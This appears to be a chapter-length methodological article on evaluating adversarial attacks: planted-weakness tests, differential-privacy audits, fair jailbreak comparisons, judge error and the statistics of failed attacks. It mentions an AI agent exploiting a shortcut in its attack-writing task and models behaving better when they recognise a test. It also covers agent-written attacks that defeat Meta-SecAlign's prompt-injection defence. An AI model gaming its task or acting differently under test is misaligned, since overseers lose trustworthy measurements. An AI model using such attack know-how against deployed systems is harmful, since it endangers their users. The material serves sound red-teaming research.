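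The other flawed evaluation, by Zhang and Wang, passed because the test was so easy that a weak attack could do well. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even after the researchers had increased the inner group to 9,999 alterations.

Some attacks that had broken their targets also failed the test. For each of the thirteen defences, the researchers had a stronger attack that cut robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points, but four of these attacks missed the pass mark. Their low scores do not invalidate the breaks and suggest only that an even stronger attack may exist. Likewise, if a developer's own attack scores low, the evidence for the defence is poor, but the defence may still be sound.

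### How hard should the test be?

A tester can adjust how hard the planted weakness is to find. Enlarging the inner group makes it harder, because the new layer must keep the original label on more images and so becomes more robust. Moving the dividing line between the two labels closer to the planted example also makes it harder, because fewer images then count as a success. Planting several examples instead of one makes the test easier.

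The researchers moved the line while testing three attacks on one defence. On the real defence, the original attack had left robust accuracy at 32.32%, AutoAttack's version of PGD at 8.16%, and FAB at 0.71%. As the line moved closer to the planted example, the scores of random search and the two weaker attacks fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. The harder test therefore distinguished the well-suited attack from the two poorly suited ones.

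If the test is too hard, the planted weakness may be harder to find than any weakness in the real defence, and a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. If no version gives that result, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the tester compares the attack's score with that of random search on the same version. A much higher score for the attack is evidence that its method helps it find the planted weakness. Without that comparison, a tester could keep easing the test until almost any attack passed.

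The method has to be adapted for classifiers without an ordinary final layer. The researchers adapted it for an ensemble and for a classifier that compares images with stored prototypes, but they expect this to be hard or impossible for some other designs.

### Comparing an attack with a proven limit

A planted weakness shows whether an attack can find one particular flaw. For some systems, such as certified image classifiers, there is a proven limit on how well any permitted attacker can do. Differential privacy provides such a limit on how much a trained model reveals about any single training record. Researchers check these guarantees by attacking the systems, which they call auditing.

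Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy limit, not the limit on image changes that shares its symbol. A small ε means adding or removing one record hardly changes what training produces. The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, typically 1 in 100,000 in these audits.

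In an audit, the attacker receives a model trained on one of the two datasets and guesses whether the extra record was included. Let FP be the share of cases in which it reports the record when it was absent, and FN the share in which it misses the record when it was present. The definition allows the attacker to detect the record at most e^ε · FP + δ of the time. With ε = 4, e^ε is about 55, so an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect the record at most 55% of the time. With ε = 1, the maximum is 2.7%. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest ε consistent with the attacker's results:

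ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FN) / FP).

The same formula holds with FP and FN exchanged, and auditors use whichever version gives the larger value. They also use cautiously high estimates of both error rates to allow for chance. The result is the measured leakage, which should not exceed the proven limit if the proof and the code are correct, apart from rare statistical errors.

### Six attackers against the same guarantee

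In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Song and colleagues audited DP-SGD, the most common private training method for neural networks. At each training step, DP-SGD limits how much any one record can influence the model, then adds random noise.

Their weakest attacker chose an ordinary image and saw only the trained model's outputs for it. On a model with a proven leakage limit of 4, it measured 0.31. The researchers say such a result could mean that the proof is too pessimistic or, in their words, "This attack is weak." To find out which, they gave the attacker more power in stages.

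Measured leakage was higher when the attacker used a record designed to disturb the model instead of an ordinary one. Seeing the model after every training step added little unless the attacker could also insert a new record at each step. On a collection of shopping records with a limit of 2, the ability to insert those records raised measured leakage from 0.25 to 0.37. Inserting gradients directly, as a participant in some shared training systems can, raised it again.

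The strongest attacker also controlled the rest of the training data. It chose examples that the model already labelled perfectly, and the researchers set the learning rate to zero to keep the model from changing. Only the random noise could then hide the inserted gradient. This attacker measured 3.6 against a limit of 4, so the proof is close to exact for the attacker it describes. Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the guarantee covers this case.

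That doesn't show how much an outsider could learn. The strongest attacker had far more permission, so its success doesn't show that the weakest one was poorly designed. The 0.31 might be close to the most an outsider could extract, or a more skilful outsider might extract much more. The proof's limit is 4 in either case.

The number of trials also limited the scores. The weakest attacker detected the record 1.7% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Those rates alone give a leakage of ln(0.017/0.002), or about 2.1. But a 0.2% rate in 1,000 trials is only about two false alarms, and allowing for chance reduces the figure to 0.31. Even an attacker that made no errors in 1,000 trials could not have measured more than 5.60, well short of a limit of 10, because its true error rate could still be about 0.37%, and ln(0.9963/0.0037) is 5.60.

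### Better statistics as well as better attacks

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, came much closer to the proven limit on ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, where the limit was 8, they measured a leakage of about 7.1. They report that the 2021 methods had measured less than 1. As in the earlier audit, the attacker could see every training step and insert gradients.

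Much of the gain came from the analysis of the results. The usual formula covers any private method, and it gives a high ε only if the attacker makes very few errors of one kind. DP-SGD adds noise with a known bell-shaped distribution, which limits how few errors even a perfect attacker can make. In one example with a true ε of 1, the usual formula would have given only 0.3 for the best possible attack at a 23% false-alarm rate. An auditor who knows the shape of the noise can infer the rare outcomes from the common ones.

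On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, the usual analysis of this attack gave 3.63, and the analysis fitted to the noise gave 5.80. Also using a Bayesian method of allowing for chance raised the figure to 7.09. An auditor who saw only the 3.63 might have blamed the attack for a shortfall that came largely from the statistical analysis. The new audit also needed only two training runs instead of thousands, because every step of training provided evidence. Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation further, as in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025).

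The table compares several audits with different limits and training set-ups, so it shows only roughly how much each change in the attacker or the analysis mattered.

| Audit | What the attacker could do | Training data | Proven limit | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | See outputs only | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 2021 | See every step, insert gradients, choose all the data | Specially built | 4 | 3.6 |
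| 2023 | See every step, insert gradients | CIFAR-10 | 8 | About 7.1 |
| 2023 | Insert one record, see the final model | CIFAR-10 | 8 | About 1.6 |
| 2024 | Black-box access, worst-case starting parameters | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96 |

The last row comes from Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The proof holds whatever parameters the model starts with, so they chose ones that would make the inserted record easier to detect. With only 1,000 training records, measured leakage on CIFAR-10 rose to 6.95. This suggests that earlier black-box audits had missed leakage that the guarantee permits. However, an outsider who can only query a finished model usually could not have chosen its starting parameters, so part of the increase again comes from giving the attacker extra permission.

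A weak attack can also mislead researchers about what causes leakage. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) suggested that leakage depends on the dataset. The 2023 audit found nearly the same leakage on three very different datasets, including one made of random pixels with random labels. Nasr and colleagues attribute the earlier finding mostly to weaker attacks. Their black-box results also varied widely by dataset and network, so the disagreement concerns attackers who can see all of training.

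### When the measured leakage exceeds the limit

If an audit measures more leakage than the proof allows, there is probably a mistake in the proof or, more often, in the code. The 2022 framework found potential violations of this kind in existing software. Nasr and colleagues tested how well audits catch such mistakes by planting three bugs in DP-SGD code with a claimed leakage limit of 1.27 for a single training step.

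The first bug applied the limit on each record's influence only after averaging the records. Every audit method detected a violation, but the older ones measured a leakage below 10, which could suggest that some privacy remained. The new method measured more than 35. The second bug drew the noise from only 100 possible patterns, and two of the older methods did not detect it.

The third bug made the code add too little noise. The new audit detected it when the true value was 1.57, only slightly above the claimed limit. The older methods found no violation even at 2.17, so a developer who relied on them would have approved code that didn't meet its guarantee.

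## How do you show that a new attacker beats the baselines?

Papers that present a new attacker usually claim it is stronger than existing ones. That claim can be wrong even if every attack in the comparison runs correctly, because the new attacker may have had more tries, more computing power, a more lenient judge or better luck.

### Counting the tries

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. GCG, a well-known gradient attack, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the two attacks did not get the same number of tries.

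GCG took 500 steps to build a string of text for each request, and the testers then collected one response from the model. Generation Exploitation left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It tried 49 settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising of these, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted that response.

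If each response has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, the same attack could score 1% with one response per request and 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, with k = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, by testing 392 of the 500 strings it produced while it ran.

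They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model easier to jailbreak. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except under the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

More randomness gave more of the requests at least a small chance of success on each try, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

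### Asking again as a baseline

Any attacker that gets many tries per goal should have to beat a baseline that simply repeats the request. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. They set the model's randomness high and collected 50 responses to each request without changing its wording. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses succeeded.

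The baseline for this model was 31% in the earlier comparison because it used only one response to each unaltered request, while the jailbreaks got about 50 attempts. The best jailbreak scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%. Much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over plain requests could therefore come from the extra attempts.

The 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable, because the two studies used different judges. The baseline also needs control over the model's randomness, which a customer typing into a chatbot may not have. Many of the requests were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if the model complied. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, but it is still a score to beat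 for new jailbreaks tested on these requests.

### Differences that the judge creates

Even with equal tries, an imperfect judge can make one attacker look stronger than another. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For attacks with one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as

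TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two attackers each truly succeed on 30% of goals, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes from either. The first attacker writes ordinary sentences, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its failures. The second adds strings of nonsense that often make the model ramble, and the judge mistakes 25% of those failures for compliance. The measured rates are then:

- first attacker: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%
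- second attacker: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 44.5%

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Testing on more goals would not remove it, and with enough goals it would become statistically significant. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both attackers isn't enough either. If both attackers truly succeed half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, their measured rates can still be 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors may be mostly missed successes for one attacker and mostly failures counted as successes for the other.

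False positives also add up over many tries, because each try gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, an attacker that never succeeds will score about 98% with 392 tries. The real effect is probably smaller, since a judge's errors on similar responses are unlikely to be fully independent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with five attacks on four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had already accepted as harmful. By the paper's counts they agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The text attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that "harmless" was the most common rating.)

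The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of judge-accepted responses that people had confirmed. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, looked like the strongest attack before this correction and the weakest after it. The correction is rough because people labelled only the responses that the judge had accepted, so it removes false successes but can't restore real ones that the judge missed.

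Testers who also label a sample of rejected responses can estimate both error rates and solve the formula for the true success rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the labelled sample and the test itself.

Evaluators need to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each attacker. In the example, correcting the second attacker's 44.5% with the judge's error rates on that attacker gives the right answer, 30%. Correcting it with the error rates on the first attacker gives 46.5%, which widens the false gap between the two attackers from 14 points to 16.5.

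Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when comparing two language models on exam questions. Applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. On the biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The correction divides by this value, so at 0.09 a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of more than ten points. When comparing attackers, people should therefore label responses from each attacker separately, and treat any corrected score with caution if the judge can barely tell success from failure.

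### Equal computing and a common yardstick

Image attacks avoid most judging problems, but their developers have often compared new attacks with older ones that were run on different models, with different software and amounts of computing. The benchmark *AttackBench* tests gradient attacks under the same rules. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six software libraries and the attacks' developers. Its website gives a total of 815 comparisons on nine classifiers.

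Attacks given the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation, so limiting steps would not make the comparison fair. An ordinary step needs one forward pass through the network, to compute its output, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient, but some attacks use more passes per step or restart several times. *AttackBench* therefore counts every pass and stops an attack after 2,000 passes on an image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. It keeps the best altered image the attack found at any point, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one.

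For each image, the benchmark then finds the smallest change with which any of the attacks fooled the classifier. Together, these smallest changes form an imaginary attack that none of the real ones can beat. Each real attack's score depends on how close its results come to those of the imaginary attack.

For example, suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack found have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 2.5, and a limit of 4 is just large enough to break all four images. Now suppose one attack needs changes of 1, 3, 4 and 4, which average 3. Its score is

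(4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.67.

An attack that matched the best result on every image would score 1, and one that found nothing within the limit would score 0. *AttackBench* calculates the score from the area under a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the change, which gives the same answer in this simple case. It then averages the scores over several classifiers, so an attack can't rank at the top by working well on only one of them.

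The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. The self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in its developers' code when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes, but about 26% in another library. That library's version restarted five times by default instead of once, and used up its passes before it had searched for smaller changes. On larger photographs and with a different measure of change, the developers' code scored 36.2%, while a third library's version, which used a different loss function by default, scored 95.9%. A researcher who compared a new attack with a weaker version could have reported a large improvement even though a stronger version of the old attack was already available.

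The score compares each attack with the best known result, which is not necessarily the best possible one, so a strong new attack would lower the scores of all the others. Attacks that use the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time to run. *AttackBench* left nearly all settings at their defaults, whereas an adequate baseline needs settings chosen for the target. Its ranking is a good guide to which attack to try first, but a low-ranked attack might do much better with tuning.

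### Luck from one run to the next

Many attacks make random choices, so the same attack can do well on one run and badly on the next. Researchers have studied this problem in fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers did not report how many times each tool was run, and Klees and colleagues inferred that it was run once.

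They then compared AFL, a popular fuzzing tool, with AFLFast, a newer version, usually running each at least 30 times. The table shows how many crashes the tools found in nm, a program that lists the names inside a compiled file. Each tool alters a starting file, and the choice of file affects the result.

| Comparison | Starting file | Running time | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | Empty | 24 hours | about 1,200 | about 800 |
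| Median of many runs | Empty | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| Median of many runs | One small valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Median of many runs | Three sample files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Median of many runs | Three sample files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

A paper that reported only one of these rows would have reached a conclusion that depended on which row it chose. AFL did better in the single runs, but over many runs from the same starting file, AFLFast found nearly three times as many crashes. With the small valid file, the tools did equally well. With three sample files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours and AFL was ahead after 24, and both differences were too large to be explained by chance.

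Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test to judge whether a difference between tools is due to chance. The test ranks the results of all the runs together and checks whether one tool's runs tend to rank above the other's. It can't find a significant difference with very few runs. If two equally good tools run three times each, the six ranks can be split between them in 20 equally likely ways. In two of those, all three runs of one tool beat all three of the other. Even the clearest possible result therefore has a 10% chance of happening by luck, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With four runs each, that chance falls to about 3%.

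Many researchers have continued to run too few trials. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 63% used no statistical test and 55% included an experiment with fewer than ten runs. In eight papers, the tools got unequal computing resources, usually to the new tool's advantage. In four papers, for example, the new tool's preparation time was not counted.

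*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that rankings also changed with the number of runs. AFLFast was clearly behind AFL after ten runs but level with it after 30. Rankings differed between random selections of 15 target programs, too. The paper advises researchers with a limited computing budget to do more runs rather than longer ones.

The comparison also depends on what the researchers count. Two crashing inputs can trigger the same bug, and the tools' automatic methods for spotting duplicates work poorly. Klees and colleagues traced 57,142 supposedly unique crashing inputs for one program to just nine bugs. When Schloegel and colleagues re-tested a tool called MemLock on three programs, it produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three bugs where AFL found four. Researchers who measure attacks by counting successful prompts instead of achieved goals risk the same mistake,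 since a hundred variations on one prompt may exploit a single weakness.

### A paired test on 200 goals

Suppose a new attacker and a baseline each try the same 200 goals, with equal budgets and a reliable judge. The results are:

| | Baseline succeeds | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| New attacker succeeds | 70 | 30 |
| New attacker fails | 12 | 88 |

The new attacker succeeds on 100 of the 200 goals and the baseline on 82, so their success rates are 50% and 41%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Both attackers achieve 70 of the goals and neither achieves 88, so only the other 42, where one succeeds and the other fails, are evidence of which is better.

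If the two attackers were equally strong, each of those 42 goals would be equally likely to go to either of them, like the toss of a coin. The new attacker would win 21 on average, with a standard deviation of √42/2, or about 3.2. It actually won 30, which is nearly 2.8 standard deviations above the average. McNemar's test squares this distance. If b is the number of goals that only the new attacker achieved and c is the number that only the baseline achieved, the statistic is

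(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7.

The usual threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84. A value of 7.7 or more would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 15 points. The new attacker is therefore probably stronger, but its advantage could be small.

A test that ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 200 goals would give a statistic of about 3.3. That is below the threshold, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that they had found no difference. Pairing helps because some goals are easy for both attackers and some are hard for both, and the paired test removes that shared variation. But the same 9-point gain could have come from 60 goals that only the new attacker achieved and 42 that only the baseline achieved, and the paired statistic would then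 be about 3.2, which is not significant. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each goal as well as the totals.

The 12 goals that only the baseline achieved are a reason to keep it in the pool of attacks.

McNemar's test assumes that the goals are independent, and ten rewordings of the same request provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests. The test also doesn't account for variation between runs, so if the attackers make random choices, researchers should repeat the whole comparison or run each attacker several times on every goal. Finally, the test assumes that the researchers chose the new attacker before they saw these results. If they tried 20 versions that were no better than the baseline, they could expect about one to pass at the 5% level by luck. They should pick a version using one set of goals and then test it once on held-out goals.

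### A full case: attacks written by an AI agent

*Claudini* (2026) describes an unusually well-controlled comparison. The researchers gave the code and results of 33 published attacks on language models to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the agent to write a better attack, test it, study the results and try again. The agent wrote programs that search for attacking text, rather than writing the text itself.

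In the central task, each attack has to find 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that make a model produce ten tokens chosen at random. The score is the loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to those ten tokens, so lower is better. The task involves no harmful requests and needs no judge. Because the target is random, an attack can't rely on tricks such as getting the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase.

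The agent ran about 100 experiments, first on the model Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B and finally Gemma-7B. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to try 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best published attacks. Every attack had the same computing limit on each target. The researchers then scored the attacks on new random targets and on five models, two of which the agent had not used.

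The table shows the average loss for two of the agent's attacks, versions 82 and 53, which tied for the best overall average. It compares them with tuned I-GCG, the strongest single baseline, and with the best baseline for each model.

| Model | Tuned I-GCG | Best baseline on that model | Version 82 | Version 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 3.05 | 4.49 | 4.17 |
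| Gemma-7B | 3.27 | 2.44 | 2.33 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, held out | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B, held out | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Average | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Both of the agent's attacks beat every baseline on average, but not on every model. They lost to tuned I-GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model, and to ADC, a 2024 attack run with its ordinary settings, on Gemma-2-2B. A tester who knew in advance which baseline would do best on each model would have averaged 2.00, not far behind the agent's 1.85. Choosing among the agent's attacks in the same way would have averaged 1.53. A tester who can run only one attack should probably choose one of the agent's, but a tester who can run several should include the older attacks too.

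Tuning the baselines made the comparison much fairer. The best untuned baseline averaged 3.23, so without tuning the agent's lead would have looked about twice as large. The agent didn't win by making more attempts, since Optuna made 2,500 in total. But Optuna tuned only on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agent practised on three models, and settings that suit one model can do worse on others. Tuning ADC on Qwen cut its loss there from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on all four other models, and its average rose from 4.47 to 6.03. Some of the agent's lead may come from practising on more models. Tuning the baselines on all three would have removed that advantage.

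Because all the attacks had the same computing limit, the agent's attacks can't have done better just by running for longer. The limit covers only running a finished attack, not the computing the agent used to read code and plan its next experiment. This omission matters when judging whether an agent develops attacks more efficiently than automatic tuning does, but not to a tester who just wants the strongest attack available.

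Held-out targets show whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it. Optuna's settings kept improving on the practice targets after they had stopped improving on held-out ones, while the agent's gains carried over. But testing on held-out targets doesn't reveal a shortcut that works on every target. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 as the agent, it found within eight attempts that the 15-token input had room for the ten target tokens, and it started its search from an input that already contained them. This attack reached a loss of 0.04 on held-out targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, better than version 82, although its search was no better. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison. It later did worse than the best tuned baseline on a realistic prompt-injection task.

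The researchers also ran the agent without the library of earlier attacks, starting it with only GCG but still letting it search the internet. Its best loss on the practice targets for Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Automatic tuning of the published attacks had reached 1.41, so the agent did worse than ordinary tuning when it lacked the library. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the agent mostly recombined existing ideas and adjusted their settings. The resulting attacks can still be stronger, and a tester doesn't need an attack to be original.

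One successful run could also have been lucky. A separate run with a different model, Kimi K2.6, produced the same combination of two older attacks that the Claude agent had found, and reached a loss of 0.24 on held-out targets for Qwen. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the result on Qwen, but it doesn't show how much results would vary across all five models. The comparison may also be unfair to some of the older attacks, because the researchers removed parts designed for jailbreaking, such as feedback from a judge, to fit them to the random-token task. Best-of-N did very badly here, but that shows only that it is poor at forcing random tokens.

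The prompt-injection task gives some evidence that the gains matter outside the random-token task. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, and the attacker had to make it print one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best attack succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, and the best tuned baseline succeeded on 41 (82%). The new attack therefore succeeded on nine instructions where the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on none where the new attack failed. This gives a McNemar's statistic of 9²/9 = 9, well above the threshold of 3.84. That statistic somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers tried several of the agent's attacks on this task and reported the best.

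## How much does it prove when a strong attacker fails?

If an attacker works properly and beats the baselines but fails against a new defence, that failure is evidence that the defence is sound. Testers can measure this evidence in two ways. A confidence bound gives an upper limit on how often the attack would succeed if they kept running it. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the failure if the defence is weak with its probability if the defence is sound.

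### No successes in 300 tries

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, so a long run of failures makes large values of p hard to believe. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves

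(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tries without a success, the bound is 1%, or 0.99% by the exact formula. This means that an attack with a true success rate of 1% or more would fail 300 times in a row at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

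Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A report of no successful attacks raises the same questions, because a judge that misses real successes will also produce a count of zero.

A success rate of 1% per try can still be dangerous. An attacker with 100 independent tries at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester needs about 5,800 tries without a success.

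When a defence has several layers, the bounds on their failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an attack has to get past a filter and then the model's own refusals, and each layer has stopped all 300 of its test attacks, which gives a bound of 1% per layer. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.01%, but an attack that fools the filter may also be more likely to fool the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a more cautious bound, published in 2020, that does not assume independence. It divides 3 by the total number of tests on the layers that must fail together, which here gives 3/600, or 0.5%, fifty times the multiplied figure.

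### Tries that share a blind spot

The bound covers only more tries of the same kind. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a phone app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A testing tool that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, however many inputs it tries. If the tool finds nothing, that is evidence only about the risk from that tool, or from an attacker with a similar or weaker one.

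Testers can also overlook what they should be checking. In 2018 Google released a picture-cropping tool with its Android system, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped-out part stayed in the file. Somebody who cropped a card number out of a photo might have shared the number anyway. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, uses the case to show that people may recognise a security requirement only after someone has violated it. A tester who checked only the visible picture would have found no failures, however many times they tried.

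Even attacks that look different may be variations on a few ideas. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July paper from APIsec Research Labs, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If n prompts fall into families of m similar ones, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate prompts, where ρ measures how strongly the results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single try.

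Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Most of those questions came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how much the test sets differ from what real attackers send. But without a reason to think the test prompts resemble real attacks, a test in which no prompt succeeds puts no limit on how often real attacks would.

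Adding a second attacker helps if it can find flaws the first one misses, but AI models may miss many of the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate or came from the same developer. Neither paper studied attacks, so they give only indirect reason to doubt that a test with three AI attackers is three times as informative as a test with one.

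### How likely was the attack to fail anyway?

If an attacker fails in all 300 attempts, the system may be secure, or the attacker may be unable to break any system. To judge how much the failures prove, a tester needs to know how often the same attacker fails against weak systems.

Write W for "the system is weak", S for "the system is sound" and F for "the attack failed". By Bayes' theorem, the probability of W after the failure is P(W) · P(F | W) / P(F), and the probability of S is P(S) · P(F | S) / P(F). Dividing the first by the second removes P(F):

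P(W | F) / P(S | F) = [P(W) / P(S)] × [P(F | W) / P(F | S)].

The left side is the odds that the system is weak, given that the attack failed. The first factor on the right is the odds before the test, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If the attack succeeds against a share w of weak systems and a share s of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is (1 − w)/(1 − s). Kaur expresses this ratio in bits, and each bit of evidence for soundness halves the odds that the system is weak.

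The first three rows of the table use Kaur's rates, which are illustrations and not measurements. The fourth adds a less successful attacker for comparison. The last column assumes that the system was equally likely to be weak or sound before the test.

| Success against weak systems | Success against sound systems | Likelihood ratio after a failure | Evidence | Chance that the system is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
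| 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 2/3 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 1/2 | 1 bit | 33% |

The arithmetic for the first row is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and log₂ 9 = 3.17. The attacker in the third row is just as successful against weak systems, but its failure proves nothing, because it was equally likely to fail against weak and sound systems. The attacker in the fourth row breaks far fewer weak systems than the one in the second, yet its failure is stronger evidence that a system is sound. A stronger attacker gives better evidence when its extra strength helps distinguish weak systems from sound ones. Testers can't determine whether it does from the attack success rate on weak systems alone.

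Kaur uses "sound" to mean that the risk is acceptable, so an attack can sometimes get a harmful answer from a sound model. Under the stricter definition, by which no permitted attack works, an attack can succeed against a sound system only if the judge is mistaken or the attacker breaks the rules. If neither happens, s is zero, the ratio is 1 − w, and any increase in the attacker's success against weak systems makes its failure more informative.

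A tester needs estimates of both rates to use the ratio. The tester can estimate w by running the attack on copies with planted weaknesses, but the number of copies limits how much a later failure can prove. Suppose the attack breaks all 20 of 20 copies. The 95% upper bound on its chance of missing a weakness is still 14%, so even if s is zero, the tester can confidently claim a ratio of only about 1/7. Real weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it does later. Estimating s is harder still, because the tester needs systems already known to be acceptable. Kaur advises using a cautiously high figure for s, which may understate the strength of the evidence.

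### A clean result on 520 fixed prompts

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model would respond harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. If a model gives no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77,

which is 0.375 bits. Someone who began by thinking the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%. Matching the 3.17 bits from one failed campaign in the first row of the earlier table would take about 4,400 prompts.

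Kaur's figures show that the same 520 prompts are far more informative about common harms. In each row, the acceptable model's rate is half the unsafe model's.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Chance that the unsafe model gives a clean result | Evidence from a clean result | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.78 bits | 458 |
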